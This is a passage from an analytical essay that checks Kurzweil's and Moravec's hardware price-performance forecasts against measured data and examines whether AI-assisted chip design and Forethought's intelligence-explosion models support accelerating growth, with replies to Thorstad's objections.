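The formula's prediction is about 290 times too high. The formula predicted the measured value for 2017, so the hardware was about eight years behind the curve. It was also falling further behind, since the curve's doubling time in 2025 is 0.9 years.

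If price-performance keeps doubling every 1.7 years, $1,000 will buy 10¹⁶ operations a second in about 2035, or between 2034 and 2039 given Epoch AI's margin of error. Kurzweil's main forecast was for 2020. Besides his own curve, he relied on the semiconductor industry's projections, which he said in the 2005 article gave that date, so the industry was too optimistic as well.

Even 1.75 × 10¹⁴ is probably a little high. Epoch AI rates Nvidia's GB300 at roughly 200 times the performance of the 2016 P100. That ratio fits the GB300's speed on four-bit numbers, which is about three times its eight-bit speed instead of the usual two. Counting only eight-bit operations would lower the average by about a fifth.

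### How far the verdict moves

Kurzweil's forecast fails by a factor of 290 on this measure but might still be close on another reasonable one. His chart used 1998 dollars, and consumer prices in the United States roughly doubled between 1998 and 2025. It also covered ordinary computers, whereas Epoch AI covers data centre chips, which carry high profit margins. *Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance* (2023), a post on the forum LessWrong that defends Kurzweil's curve, gives prices and speeds for consumer graphics cards. A commenter corrects the eight-bit speed of one card.

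| What $1,000 buys | Operations a second | Multiple of Moravec's 10¹⁴ | Kurzweil's curve for that year is too high by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average AI chip, late 2025, eight-bit | 1.75 × 10¹⁴ | 1.75 | 290 times |
| The same in 1998 dollars | 3.5 × 10¹⁴ | 3.5 | 140 times |
| The same in 2025 dollars, scaled to 32-bit | 4.4 × 10¹³ | 0.44 | 1,150 times |
| Nvidia H100, 2025, ordinary 32-bit circuits | 2.6 × 10¹² | 0.03 | 19,000 times |
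| Google TPU v6e, 2025, eight-bit | 4.5 × 10¹⁴ | 4.5 | 110 times |
| AMD RX 7600, 2023, 32-bit | 8 × 10¹³ | 0.8 | 140 times |
| Nvidia RTX 4090, 2023, eight-bit | 4.1 × 10¹⁴ | 4.1 | 26 times |

The comparison depends most on numerical precision. The third row assumes that speed falls only in proportion to the length of the numbers. On the H100's ordinary circuits it falls much further, because Nvidia gave most of the chip's arithmetic power to special circuits for AI. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) plots 32-bit speeds and warns that AI training usually runs at lower, faster precision. Low precision is fairer to Kurzweil, because he assumed neural-network calculations from 2000 on.

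Google's TPU v6e is the best chip for the money in the table of AI chips, but the comparison is unfair to Nvidia because its prices include its profit. Google designs the TPU for its own use, so Epoch AI counts what Google pays its manufacturing partners. Another commenter on the LessWrong post found costs of $17 billion on sales of $61 billion in Nvidia's accounts for the year to January 2024. If Nvidia had sold its chips at cost, buyers would have got 3.6 times as much for their money, and Kurzweil's curve would still have been about 80 times too high.

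In the most favourable case, Kurzweil's curve for 2023 is seven times too high. This case uses the RTX 4090, with its price converted to 1998 dollars and the doubled speed it can reach when half the numbers in each small group are zeros that it can skip. Two further adjustments would widen the gap. Kurzweil counted one calculation for each connection between neurons, which on a chip means a multiplication and an addition, and manufacturers count those as two operations. His chart was also for whole computers, while the prices used here are for a chip or a card alone.

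Kurzweil's forecast of 10¹⁶ for $1,000 was too high on every measure, by a factor of between about seven and several thousand. Such errors look small when converted to years because the forecast curve is so steep. A factor of 290 is only eight years of growth at the forecast rate, but about 14 years at the measured rate.

### Enough speed, too little memory

Moravec's forecast of 100 million MIPS, which he expected to be reached sometime in the 2020s, is in the middle of the table. The average AI chip passed that figure at eight-bit precision by the end of 2025. At 32-bit precision, the RX 7600 nearly reached it in 2023, while the H100's ordinary circuits fell short by a factor of almost 40.

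A more exact comparison requires converting MIPS to FLOP/s. AI Impacts' *Preliminary prices for human-level hardware* uses an empirical formula, millions of FLOP/s = 2.3 × MIPS^0.89, which gives 3 × 10¹³ FLOP/s for 100 million MIPS. The RX 7600 easily exceeds that at 32 bits, and so does the average AI chip if its speed falls only in proportion to the increase in bits. But the formula comes from older processors that weren't built to do thousands of operations at once.

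An earlier check also supported Moravec's forecast. Grace (2015) extended his chart to 2015, which gave a price of about $1 for a billion FLOP/s, and compared this with her own estimate of $3. An error of a factor of three after 17 years is good for a technology forecast.

Moravec's forecast also covered memory. He wrote that programs need it as well as speed, and that computers had always had about one megabyte for each MIPS. He put the brain's memory at 100 million megabytes, assuming that each of its 100 trillion synapses, the junctions between neurons, stores about a byte. The H100 has 80,000 megabytes and cost about $26,000 in 2025, so $1,000 bought about 3,000 megabytes of its memory, roughly 1/30,000 of Moravec's figure for the brain. Ordinary computer memory is cheaper than the fast memory on an AI chip, but not thousands of times cheaper.

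The ratio of memory to speed did not stay constant, because chip designers found ways to increase arithmetic speed much faster than memory capacity. A count of operations per second doesn't show this gap. Whether a machine with the brain's speed but a tiny fraction of its memory counts as "brain-equivalent" depends on how much of that memory a program needs. Moravec did not know how much, and his estimate of a byte per synapse was a guess.

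The $1,000 price also mattered less than Moravec expected, because companies did not wait for computing to get that cheap. In the last quarter of 2025, buyers spent $60 billion on the AI chips that Epoch AI tracks. Those chips could do about 10²² eight-bit operations a second, as many as 100 million brains would by Moravec's estimate or a million by Kurzweil's.

Even this is small next to the increase needed for one forecast that is still open. In AI Impacts' reconstruction of how Kurzweil calculated his 2045 date, the machines produced in a single year in the early 2030s can together do 10²⁶ calculations a second. At the late-2025 production rate, a year's AI chips can do 4 × 10²² calculations a second, so the computing capacity produced each year would have to rise about 2,400-fold.

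### The danger of mixing precisions

In January 2026, Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues at MIT published *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* The study covers 102 graphics processing units (GPUs), the type of chip that does most AI work. Nvidia released them for data centres between 2007 and 2025, a longer period than Epoch AI's series covers. Peak speed doubled every 1.43 years at 16 bits and every 1.67 years at 32 bits.

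Prices rose too, by about 15 percent a year. Speed per dollar grew 41 percent a year at 16 bits, doubling every 2.0 years, and 31 percent a year at 32 bits, doubling every 2.5 years. These figures are not adjusted for inflation, and adjusting them would make growth slightly faster. Launch prices are hard to find because large customers negotiate in private, so Del Sozzo and colleagues left about a third of the chips out of this part of the analysis.

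Memory per dollar grew much more slowly than peak computing speed per dollar. It rose 9 percent a year, and memory access speed per dollar rose 8 percent, so each took eight or nine years to double. A program that spends its time waiting for data has therefore sped up far less since 2007 than peak speeds have risen.

Del Sozzo and colleagues compare their results with "Huang's law", named after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. In a 2024 version of the law, Nvidia reported a thousandfold gain in eight years, from 19 trillion operations a second on the P100 to 20,000 trillion on the B200. That is a doubling time of 0.8 years, shorter than the 0.9 years on Kurzweil's curve.

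But the P100 figure is for 16-bit numbers and the B200 figure is for four-bit numbers. Halving the length usually doubles the speed, so the shorter numbers account for a factor of four. The B200 figure also assumes that the chip can skip half the numbers, which adds a factor of two. The remaining gain is about 130-fold, with a doubling time of 1.1 years. Some of that gain came from putting two pieces of silicon in one package, and the price also rose.

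Del Sozzo and colleagues warn that such a series can't continue, because numbers can't keep getting shorter. After going from 16 bits to four, a designer can halve the length only twice more before reaching a single bit. After that, any chart that bends upward because of shorter numbers will straighten again.

The MIT figures also include one switch in precision. Nvidia's chips had no fast 16-bit arithmetic before 2016, so the 16-bit series uses 32-bit speeds for those years. That may be part of the reason it grew faster than the 32-bit series.

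### Did growth speed up?

Price-performance could have missed Kurzweil's targets and still accelerated, from a lower base than he assumed. The next table compares measured doubling times with those on his curve at the middle of each period. The first three rows come from a former chip designer who commented on the LessWrong post and used Wikipedia's list of the cheapest systems for a given speed. On that list, successive hundredfold gains took six, nine and 11 years.

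| Years | What the figures cover | Measured doubling time | Kurzweil's curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1997–2003 | Cheapest systems | 0.9 years | 1.2 years |
| 2003–2012 | Cheapest systems | 1.4 years | 1.1 years |
| 2012–2023 | Cheapest systems | 1.7 years | 1.0 years |
| 2006–2021 | 470 GPU models, 32-bit | 2.5 years | 1.0 years |
| 2007–2025 | Nvidia data-centre GPUs, 16-bit | 2.0 years | 1.0 years |
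| 2023–2025 | Average AI chip | 1.7 years | 0.9 years |

The row for 2006 to 2021 comes from an earlier Epoch AI study, which gives a margin of error of 2.2 to 2.7 years. Chips that researchers commonly used for machine learning did somewhat better, at 2.1 years, though the difference could be due to chance. The chips with the best value each month did worse, at three years.

On Kurzweil's curve, price-performance rises about 26,000-fold between 2006 and 2021. With a doubling time of 2.5 years, it rises about 70-fold. The first figure is nearly 400 times the second. That gap is as large as the whole shortfall against his forecast in 2025, so most of the shortfall arose in those 15 years.

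The doubling time in the lower rows shortens from 2.5 years to 1.7 after 2021, but this may not mean that growth has picked up, because the studies cover different chips and different precisions. The fairest comparison is between data-centre chips at the prices of the day, where Del Sozzo and colleagues find growth of 41 percent a year since 2007 and Epoch AI finds 45 percent since 2023. Epoch AI's margin of error is too wide to distinguish the two rates.

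The figures are good evidence that price-performance has improved more slowly since the mid-2000s than it did around 2000, when Moravec and Kurzweil both reported that it was doubling every year. The figures don't show that the improvement is still slowing.

### Sixteen times the money

Spending feedback should have been unusually strong in these years. Quarterly spending on AI chips rose about sixteenfold, from $3.8 billion at the start of 2023 to $60.1 billion at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's table. Price-performance rose 2.5-fold over the same period.

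If Kurzweil's equations held for this market, the growth rate of price-performance would also have risen sixteenfold. The average rate over the three years was about the same as over the previous two decades.

The timing within the three years is odd too. The quarterly figures divide into two parts:

| Period | Spending | Price-performance |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2023 to mid-2024 | Rose 7.1-fold | Rose 6 percent |
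| Mid-2024 to late 2025 | Rose 2.2-fold | Rose 2.4-fold |

Price-performance hardly changed while spending was growing fastest. It rose sharply when Nvidia replaced the H100 generation with Blackwell. In the final quarter, when spending was highest, price-performance rose by only 2 or 3 percent because most buyers had already switched to Blackwell.

A defender of spending feedback could attribute this to a delay. Chips take years to design, so the money from 2023 should pay for the chips of 2026 and later, and Blackwell's designers must have done much of their work before the boom. That reply is reasonable, but it also means that the window is too short to test the idea. The window contains only one change of generation, which is little basis for predicting the next.

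The figures have other weaknesses as evidence about feedback. They record what customers paid for finished chips, not what manufacturers spent on research. High demand also lets a dominant seller keep its prices up, which lowers price-performance in the short run even if the profits later pay for better chips. Epoch AI holds the price of most models constant over time, so its series would not show a discount or a shortage. Spending can also rise for reasons other than the price of computing. Companies spent sixteen times as much on AI chips mainly because they expected AI to be valuable, and a price that barely changed until mid-2024 can't explain a sevenfold rise in purchases.

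The three years are therefore weak evidence against spending feedback. They do count against the simple version in Kurzweil's equations, where there is no delay and every extra dollar adds as much to progress as the last.

### The case for the curve

The LessWrong post argues that a doubling time of two or three years is misleading because it comes from a narrow period. Each technology follows an S-curve, so a study of GPUs alone covers one technology as it matures and misses the jump to the next. The post claims that the long trend "has persisted essentially unabated" since 1900. Its main example is the RX 7600, which cost $270 in 2023. Its curve has a doubling time of 0.93 years in 2023.

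This is a fair criticism of the GPU studies, and one way to address it is to measure across the last jump, from ordinary processors to graphics chips. The RX 7600 delivers about 1.1 million times as much computation per inflation-adjusted dollar as the Pentium II of 1998, the latest machine in Kurzweil's original table. That is an average doubling time of 15 months over 25 years.

The result partly supports the defenders. The machines in Kurzweil's table doubled in price-performance every 20 months from 1975 to 1998, so on these end points growth was faster afterwards. Part of the gain, but probably not all of it, comes from comparing a graphics card's peak speed with the time an ordinary processor took for an addition. Still, 15 months is well above 0.93 years (about 11 months), and it is longer than the 12 months Kurzweil reported for the late 1990s.

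The RX 7600 also falls below Kurzweil's curve, by a factor of about 140. The post uses its own curve, drawn by eye. A gap that size is easy to overlook on a logarithmic chart covering more than a century, because it spans only about two of the chart's roughly twenty powers of ten.

Commenters on the post questioned how the curve could continue. One pointed out that transistors can't be smaller than atoms and that erasing a bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy. The post's author replied that the curve tracks price, which can fall without faster chips as manufacturers produce more of them. Large production runs do lower costs, but the former chip designer found little profit left to cut at AMD, which makes the RX 7600. In 2023 the company earned $0.4 billion in operating income on $23 billion in sales. To keep to the curve, manufacturing costs themselves would have to halve every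 year.

The post forecast that computing would become about ten times cheaper between 2023 and 2030 on the ordinary exponential trend, and closer to a thousand times cheaper on the faster one. Epoch AI's series rose 2.7-fold from mid-2023 to the end of 2025. Over that period, steady growth towards a tenfold gain would give a 2.3-fold rise, and Kurzweil's formula gives more than sixfold. So far the data are much nearer to the ordinary exponential, though one good generation of chips could still change that.

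Steve Jurvetson, a venture capitalist, has updated Kurzweil's chart for years. In *Transcending Moore's Law* (2009, later updated), he describes the curve as a double exponential and says that price-performance has doubled every year for the past 30 years. The chart plots only the best price-performance available at each time and omits the many chips that fell below it. The newer points include AI chips rated at eight-bit precision, so the chart has the problem that Del Sozzo and colleagues describe. The latest version shows a 10²¹-fold gain over 128 years, an average doubling time of 22 months.

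In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil writes that a dollar by then bought about 11,200 times as much computing as in 2005, after inflation. His 2005 formula gives a gain of about 220,000-fold between 2005 and 2023, roughly twenty times as much. He does not make this comparison in the book's introduction, where he writes that progress has "continued to accelerate" and that the Singularity is on schedule for 2045.

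The defenders' own figures imply these averages:

| Figures | Years | Gain | Average doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jurvetson's chart | 128 | 10²¹ | 22 months |
| Kurzweil's TED talk | 85 | 7.5 × 10¹⁶ | 18 months |
| Kurzweil's 2024 book | 18 | 11,200 | 16 months |
| Pentium II to RX 7600 | 25 | 1.1 million | 15 months |

The figure for the talk is less certain than the others because it comes from informal notes, *in the past 85 years, computing power has increased by 75 quadrillion*. In those notes, Kurzweil's series ends with an Nvidia chip that does half a trillion calculations a second, apparently per dollar. That is nearly three times the eight-bit speed that the average dollar bought a year and a half later. It would fit the B200's advertised speed on four-bit numbers, with half of the numbers skipped, if the chip cost around $40,000.

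The shorter and more recent periods have shorter doubling times, as expected if growth was faster after 1945 than before. None of the averages is as short as the one year Kurzweil gave for the 1990s. He now says that doubling occurs "about every sixteen months". He describes the line on his new chart, which starts in 1939, as roughly straight, whereas in 2001 he stressed the upward bend.

He still attributes the trend to design feedback, writing that each advance makes the next easier to design. A straight line is consistent with that explanation, but equally consistent with Moravec's equations when computers don't help with design at all.

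## The argument since AI systems began to design chips, 2020 to 2026

The design software that Moravec and Kurzweil had in mind followed methods that people had written. Since about 2020, chip companies have also used systems that learn to do parts of the design work, and some of the chips these systems help design train and run AI. At Intel in the 1980s, a better processor ran the same design program faster, whereas a better AI chip can also improve the design system itself, because more computing power makes it possible to train a more capable model.

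A machine-learning system may shorten design time or produce a better chip, but the gains compound only if the improved chip speeds up the next round of design, which is much harder to document.

### Google's placement system

Before software can lay out the many small logic gates in a section of a chip, somebody has to decide where its large memory blocks go. A poor arrangement makes the wires long, which slows the chip and increases its power use. In 2020 Azalia Mirhoseini, Anna Goldie and colleagues at Google released a system that learned this task by trial and error. It placed one block at a time, received a score for the finished layout based on estimated wire length and crowding, and adjusted itself to score higher. They reported in *Nature* the next year that in under six hours the system produced layouts that matched or beat those of human experts on power, speed and area, while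 the experts had needed months.

Google later named the system AlphaChip. Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design* credits it with "superhuman chip layouts" in three successive generations of Google's TPU.

Other researchers disputed the comparison. In 2023 Andrew Kahng's group at the University of California, San Diego, rebuilt the system as far as it could from what Google had published. It found that a commercial placement program and simulated annealing, a search method from the early 1980s, generally did better. Goldie, Mirhoseini and Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, replied in 2024 that the group had not first trained the system on other layouts. They also said it had used far less computing power, stopped the training too early and tested on older kinds of chip. Training on other layouts is central to the method, so the first objection is serious. But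 Google did not release a pre-trained version until 2024, so the San Diego group would have had to train its own.

The choice of baseline also affects what AlphaChip shows about design feedback. If the critics are right, a computer still did in hours what had taken people months, but an older program could have done the same. AlphaChip's contribution to progress should therefore be measured against the best existing software, over which its advantage may be small, rather than against people working by hand.

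Both sides argued mainly about layout quality. The feedback argument depends instead on how long Google takes to design a whole TPU. Faster placement shortens that time only if other steps weren't already holding up the project.

### A circuit with fewer bits

AlphaEvolve works on programs instead of layouts. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) describes how Google's Gemini language models propose changes to code, automatic tests score each version, and the best versions become the starting point for further changes. The method suits chip design because engineers describe circuits in a programming language, Verilog, and software can check whether a rewritten circuit still does the same job.

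Google's researchers used AlphaEvolve, an AI system, to optimise an arithmetic circuit in the part of the TPU, Google's AI chip, that multiplies matrices. Engineers had already optimised the circuit heavily, but AlphaEvolve found and removed some unnecessary bits. The TPU's designers checked the change and put it into a forthcoming chip. However, the logic-synthesis software had independently caught the same redundancy, so the finished chip would probably have been no worse without AlphaEvolve.

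The measured gains in the 2025 announcement came from software. AlphaEvolve found a faster way to divide up a large matrix multiplication, which sped up that operation by 23 percent and cut Gemini's training time by 1 percent. It also cut the engineering time for such work from weeks to days. In this way, Gemini helped to train its own successors, which is closer to the loop in the argument than the Verilog result is. But if the price-performance of AI chips doubles every 1.7 years, as Epoch AI measured for 2023 to 2025, hardware alone improves it by 1 percent about every nine days.

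By the following year, according to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), engineers were regularly using the system to design the next generation of TPUs. The system also found better rules for managing a cache, a small fast memory, in two days, while earlier efforts had taken people months. Dean called a new circuit the latest example of "TPU brains helping design next-generation TPU bodies". The announcement doesn't report how much faster or cheaper the circuit made the chip, or whether the chip was ready sooner.

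### OpenAI's nine months

The strongest claim about design time concerns Jalapeño, OpenAI's first chip, which runs trained models. OpenAI (2026) announced in June that it and the chip company Broadcom had taken the chip from initial design to tape-out, when a finished design goes to the manufacturer, in nine months. OpenAI believed this was the fastest development of any advanced chip of its kind. It said its own models had sped up "parts of the design and optimization process".

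Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026), in *OpenAI Jalapeño*, count from an earlier date, the hiring of the first team members in mid-2024, and get about 16 months to tape-out in November 2025. They still consider this extremely fast and take it as evidence that AI accelerates chip design, but they also credit a large budget, practical design choices and a very good team. Nobody has timed the same team on the same chip without AI, so AI's share of the time saved is unknown.

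Design also takes up only part of the time needed to get useful chips. Shan and colleagues expect production to increase gradually during 2027, with most of that year's output coming near its end, two years after tape-out. Those two years would remain even if AI had reduced the design time to nothing.

OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) reports that, on three public models, the company's Jalapeño chip does 1.5 to 1.9 times as much work per watt as Nvidia's Blackwell systems at peak throughput. Shan and colleagues watched some of the runs in OpenAI's laboratory, though OpenAI supplied all the numbers. They think Nvidia's newer Rubin is the fairer comparison because it uses the same generation of memory. Jalapeño still does more work per watt than Rubin, but the two do nearly the same work per dollar. Jalapeño achieved these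 results without speculative decoding, a shortcut in which a quick draft model guesses ahead and the main model checks the guesses, so its costs should fall further.

Most of this advantage presumably comes from the chip's overall plan, which keeps data close to the circuits that use it. The only two figures on AI's contribution to the hardware come from OpenAI, which told Shan and colleagues that AI assistance had shrunk the matrix-multiplication circuits by 10 percent and another set of arithmetic circuits by 8 percent. A 10 percent saving leaves room for 11 percent more of the same circuits, equal to about three months of progress at Epoch AI's rate. This one-time gain is the largest hardware gain that a company has attributed to AI in these cases.

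Jalapeño can have little effect on the design of its immediate successor. OpenAI planned to start using the chip by the end of 2026, but in August it already described the second generation as "deep in development". The third generation is the earliest that could benefit much. The models that helped to design Jalapeño ran on Nvidia's hardware, and Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026) notes that OpenAI still depends on other companies' chips for training.

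In OpenAI's account of the cycle, better infrastructure leads to better models, which lead to better products and more customers, whose payments fund the next generation of infrastructure. Like Kurzweil's account, this combines feedback from design with feedback from spending, and here too a record of falling prices could not separate their effects.

### Whole processors in hours

Small companies and university groups have designed chips with less human involvement than OpenAI has. *Design Conductor* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026) describes an agent, an AI system that plans and carries out a long task with software tools. In 12 hours, the agent designed a complete processor, going from a 219-word specification to a layout ready for manufacture. On a standard test, the design scored about as well as an Intel Celeron from 2011.

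Two months later the same team published a much larger design. *Design Conductor 2.0* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026) reports that the new version of the agent could handle tasks 80 times as big, and that it turned a research paper into an accelerator for language models in 80 hours. The team ran the design at 125 MHz on an FPGA, a chip whose connections engineers can change after manufacture. As a dedicated chip it would take up 5.7 square millimetres, less than 1 percent of the area of Jalapeño's main die.

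These results are the clearest evidence that AI shortens design time, but the chips were modest. They are also evidence of feedback in software, because Krishna and colleagues attribute the 80-fold increase to better language models and a better program for coordinating them, and no chip the agent designed contributed to it.

The agents do less well at physical design. *PDAGENT-BENCH* (2026) tested 11 leading models on 353 tasks in chip layout and found that they did far better on knowledge of the subject than on work with real tools. Cadence, Synopsys and Siemens, the three big suppliers of design software, all sell their own agents, but *The state of agentic AI in chip design tools in 2026* (Downing, 2026) says that these "all answer to older tools". The older tools still do much of the calculation, and their running time limits how fast an agent can work.

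*VPR-Evolve* (2026) uses a group of agents to speed up one of those programs. The agents rewrite the source code of VPR, an open-source program that does placement and routing for FPGAs. They tailor it to a particular design and test each change by running the whole program. Over five test designs, the best results were a 79 percent cut in the program's running time and a 9.8 percent cut in the delay that limits the circuit's speed.

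This comes closest to speeding up the next round of design, since engineers can reuse many of the changes on other designs. But compared with a version of VPR whose settings had already been tuned automatically, the largest reduction in running time was only 7.8 percent, so much of the fivefold gain was probably available without rewriting the code. To show compounding, the agents would have to use the faster program to find the next improvement sooner, and then do it again.

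Investors have already funded an attempt at the full loop, in which AI designs better chips, which produce better AI, and so on. Goldie and Mirhoseini left Google to found Ricursive Intelligence on this reasoning, and the company had raised $335 million by January 2026, according to The Star's *Silicon Valley wants to build AI that can improve AI* (2026). It wants to cut chip design from years to weeks. Peddie's *AI firm uses AI to speed up chip design* puts its value at $4 billion when it had fewer than ten employees. Sequoia Capital, one of the investors, reports in *How Ricursive Intelligence’s Founders are Using AI to Shape The Future* that the founders also talk of a "designless" industry, in which any firm could order a custom chip without a design team. These are still aims, and the record supporting them is that of AlphaChip.

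### Three feedbacks instead of one

In March 2025, Forethought, a research institute in Oxford, restated the argument for the case where AI systems can do all of the research. In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) start from Good's 1965 paragraph but divide his single loop into three, each with its own delay and limit.

| Feedback | Work that AI takes over | Main delay | Chance that progress accelerates | Room for gain |
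|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI software | Research at AI companies | About three months to train a new model | 50 percent | About 10¹²-fold |
| Chip technology | Research and design at chip companies and their suppliers | Many months to make the new chips | 65 percent | About 10⁶-fold |
| Chip production | Building and running chip factories | Years to build a factory | 80 percent | About 10⁵-fold with energy captured on Earth |

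Design feedback, in Moravec and Kurzweil's sense, belongs to the second row. A factory can start on a new design within weeks, but Davidson and colleagues estimate that it would take about 12 months to make as many AI chips as already exist. They base this on Nvidia's AI chip sales, which had been doubling yearly. A company could shorten the wait for its most important projects by giving them the first new chips. Changes to the manufacturing process take longer because factories have to install them.

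Davidson and colleagues think chips could get about a million times better before they reach a physical limit, the minimum energy for erasing a bit. They think the present kind of chip can improve only about a hundredfold, which would take 11 years at today's pace.

Whether progress accelerates depends on returns to research. Let C be the computing that a dollar buys, R all the research that anyone has done on chips so far, and r the number of times C doubles when R doubles once. If AI does the research, a fixed budget buys research in proportion to C, so

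C = Rʳ and dR/dt = k·C.

The growth rate of C is then proportional to C^(1 − 1/r). As C increases, the growth rate rises if r is above one and falls if r is below one. When r is exactly one, growth is exponential, as in Kurzweil's model with constant spending. When r is above one, growth is faster than exponential even without the rising budgets that Kurzweil needed for that result.

Davidson and colleagues estimate from historical data that r is about 5 for chips. The next table shows what different values of r would mean if AI took over all chip research, with no delays and no extra money, at a time when price-performance was doubling every 1.7 years.

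| r | Years to a hundredfold gain | Years to a millionfold gain |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.0 | 3.1 |
| 2 | 4.4 | 4.9 |
| 1 | 11 | 34 |
| 0.8 | 21 | 300 |

In the first row, the last ten-thousandfold gain takes four weeks, which is impossible if replacing the world's chips takes a year. Delays would limit the pace well before then, as they do in Yudkowsky's interval argument if some months of each generation cannot be shortened. Davidson and colleagues therefore expect an explosion that needs better chips to be less sudden than one in software alone, though they think AI might also shorten the delays.

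Kurzweil thought the acceleration was already under way, but Davidson and colleagues expect it only after AI has taken over nearly all the research. Neither the slower growth since the mid-2000s nor the missed forecasts therefore count against their model. For the same reason, a century of computing data can test only one part of their argument, the value of r.

They chose 65 percent rather than something close to certainty because r will fall as chips approach physical limits, and because the historical figure covers all research spending, including equipment. The percentages also leave out regulation and conflict. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) call their analysis in a companion paper, *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, a rough note and say they are less confident in its methods and conclusions.

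### Thorstad's objection and the same numbers

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad argues that claims of an intelligence explosion rest on poorly supported assumptions about growth. He thinks sustained acceleration is an extraordinary claim that needs correspondingly strong evidence. His main reason for doubt is that good ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones.

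Moore's law is one of Thorstad's examples. *Summary against the singularity hypothesis*, a short account of the paper, describes how the industry sustained the doublings between 1971 and 2014 only by putting ever more into research. Thorstad uses figures from the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who estimated that research effort rose 18-fold. On the usual reading, a researcher in 2014 achieved an eighteenth of what one had achieved in 1971. This quantifies Hanson's 1998 objection that design tasks had been getting harder. Thorstad adds that even a small decline in research productivity becomes large when it compounds over many rounds of self-improvement.

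But the same numbers also support the other side. The number of transistors on a chip doubled every two years, or about 21.5 times over those 43 years. Research effort rose 18-fold, or just over four doublings. Dividing the first number of doublings by the second gives r = 5.2, almost exactly the value that Davidson and colleagues use. (Magee's figures for research spending give a little over 3.) Each doubling of transistors took about 14 percent more research than the one before, which is a heavy burden for an industry whose workforce grows slowly. If chips did the research, each doubling would also double the number of researchers a fixed budget could pay for, far more than the 14 percent increase needed.

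The main reply to Thorstad is that the supply of human researchers limited how much effort the industry could add in the past, and full automation would remove that limit. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* makes this argument about software, where better AI means more digital researchers, who then improve AI again. It also acknowledges that returns on past research into algorithms could be below one, in which case the process would fade. Davidson's central estimate in the piece was three years of AI progress in one year, and he considered ten years in one possible.

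Thorstad's compounding point is much weaker once the supply of researchers compounds along with the research each doubling requires. If r stays at 5, then after 20 more doublings of price-performance, about a millionfold gain, the next doubling would take 16 times as much research, but a million times as many researchers would be available to do it. On these terms, the objection would succeed only if r fell below one, a far steeper decline in research productivity than the one Thorstad describes in chips. That could happen near a physical limit, or if the present kind of chip can't be improved much further and no successor is ready.

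A stronger objection is that chip research also requires physical work. Engineers have to make test wafers, measure them and build new machines, and most of the equipment they use doesn't multiply when computing gets cheaper. With r at 5, doubling the AI workforce while the number of laboratories stays the same accelerates progress only if it raises research output by more than 15 percent. That seems a small increase, and early on the added designers would probably achieve it. But if every new idea needs its own experiment and the laboratories are already at full capacity, the added designers contribute nothing and the doubling time never shrinks.

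The successes so far come mostly from the part of the work where this matters least. AlphaEvolve and the agents behind *VPR-Evolve* can try thousands of versions because software scores each one without anybody making a chip. Davidson and colleagues expect automation to reach chip research later than AI software, partly because hardware experiments have to be done physically. The 18-fold figure doesn't show how much of the past rise in performance came from designs that a computer could have tested, and how much came from new materials and machines that somebody had to build first.
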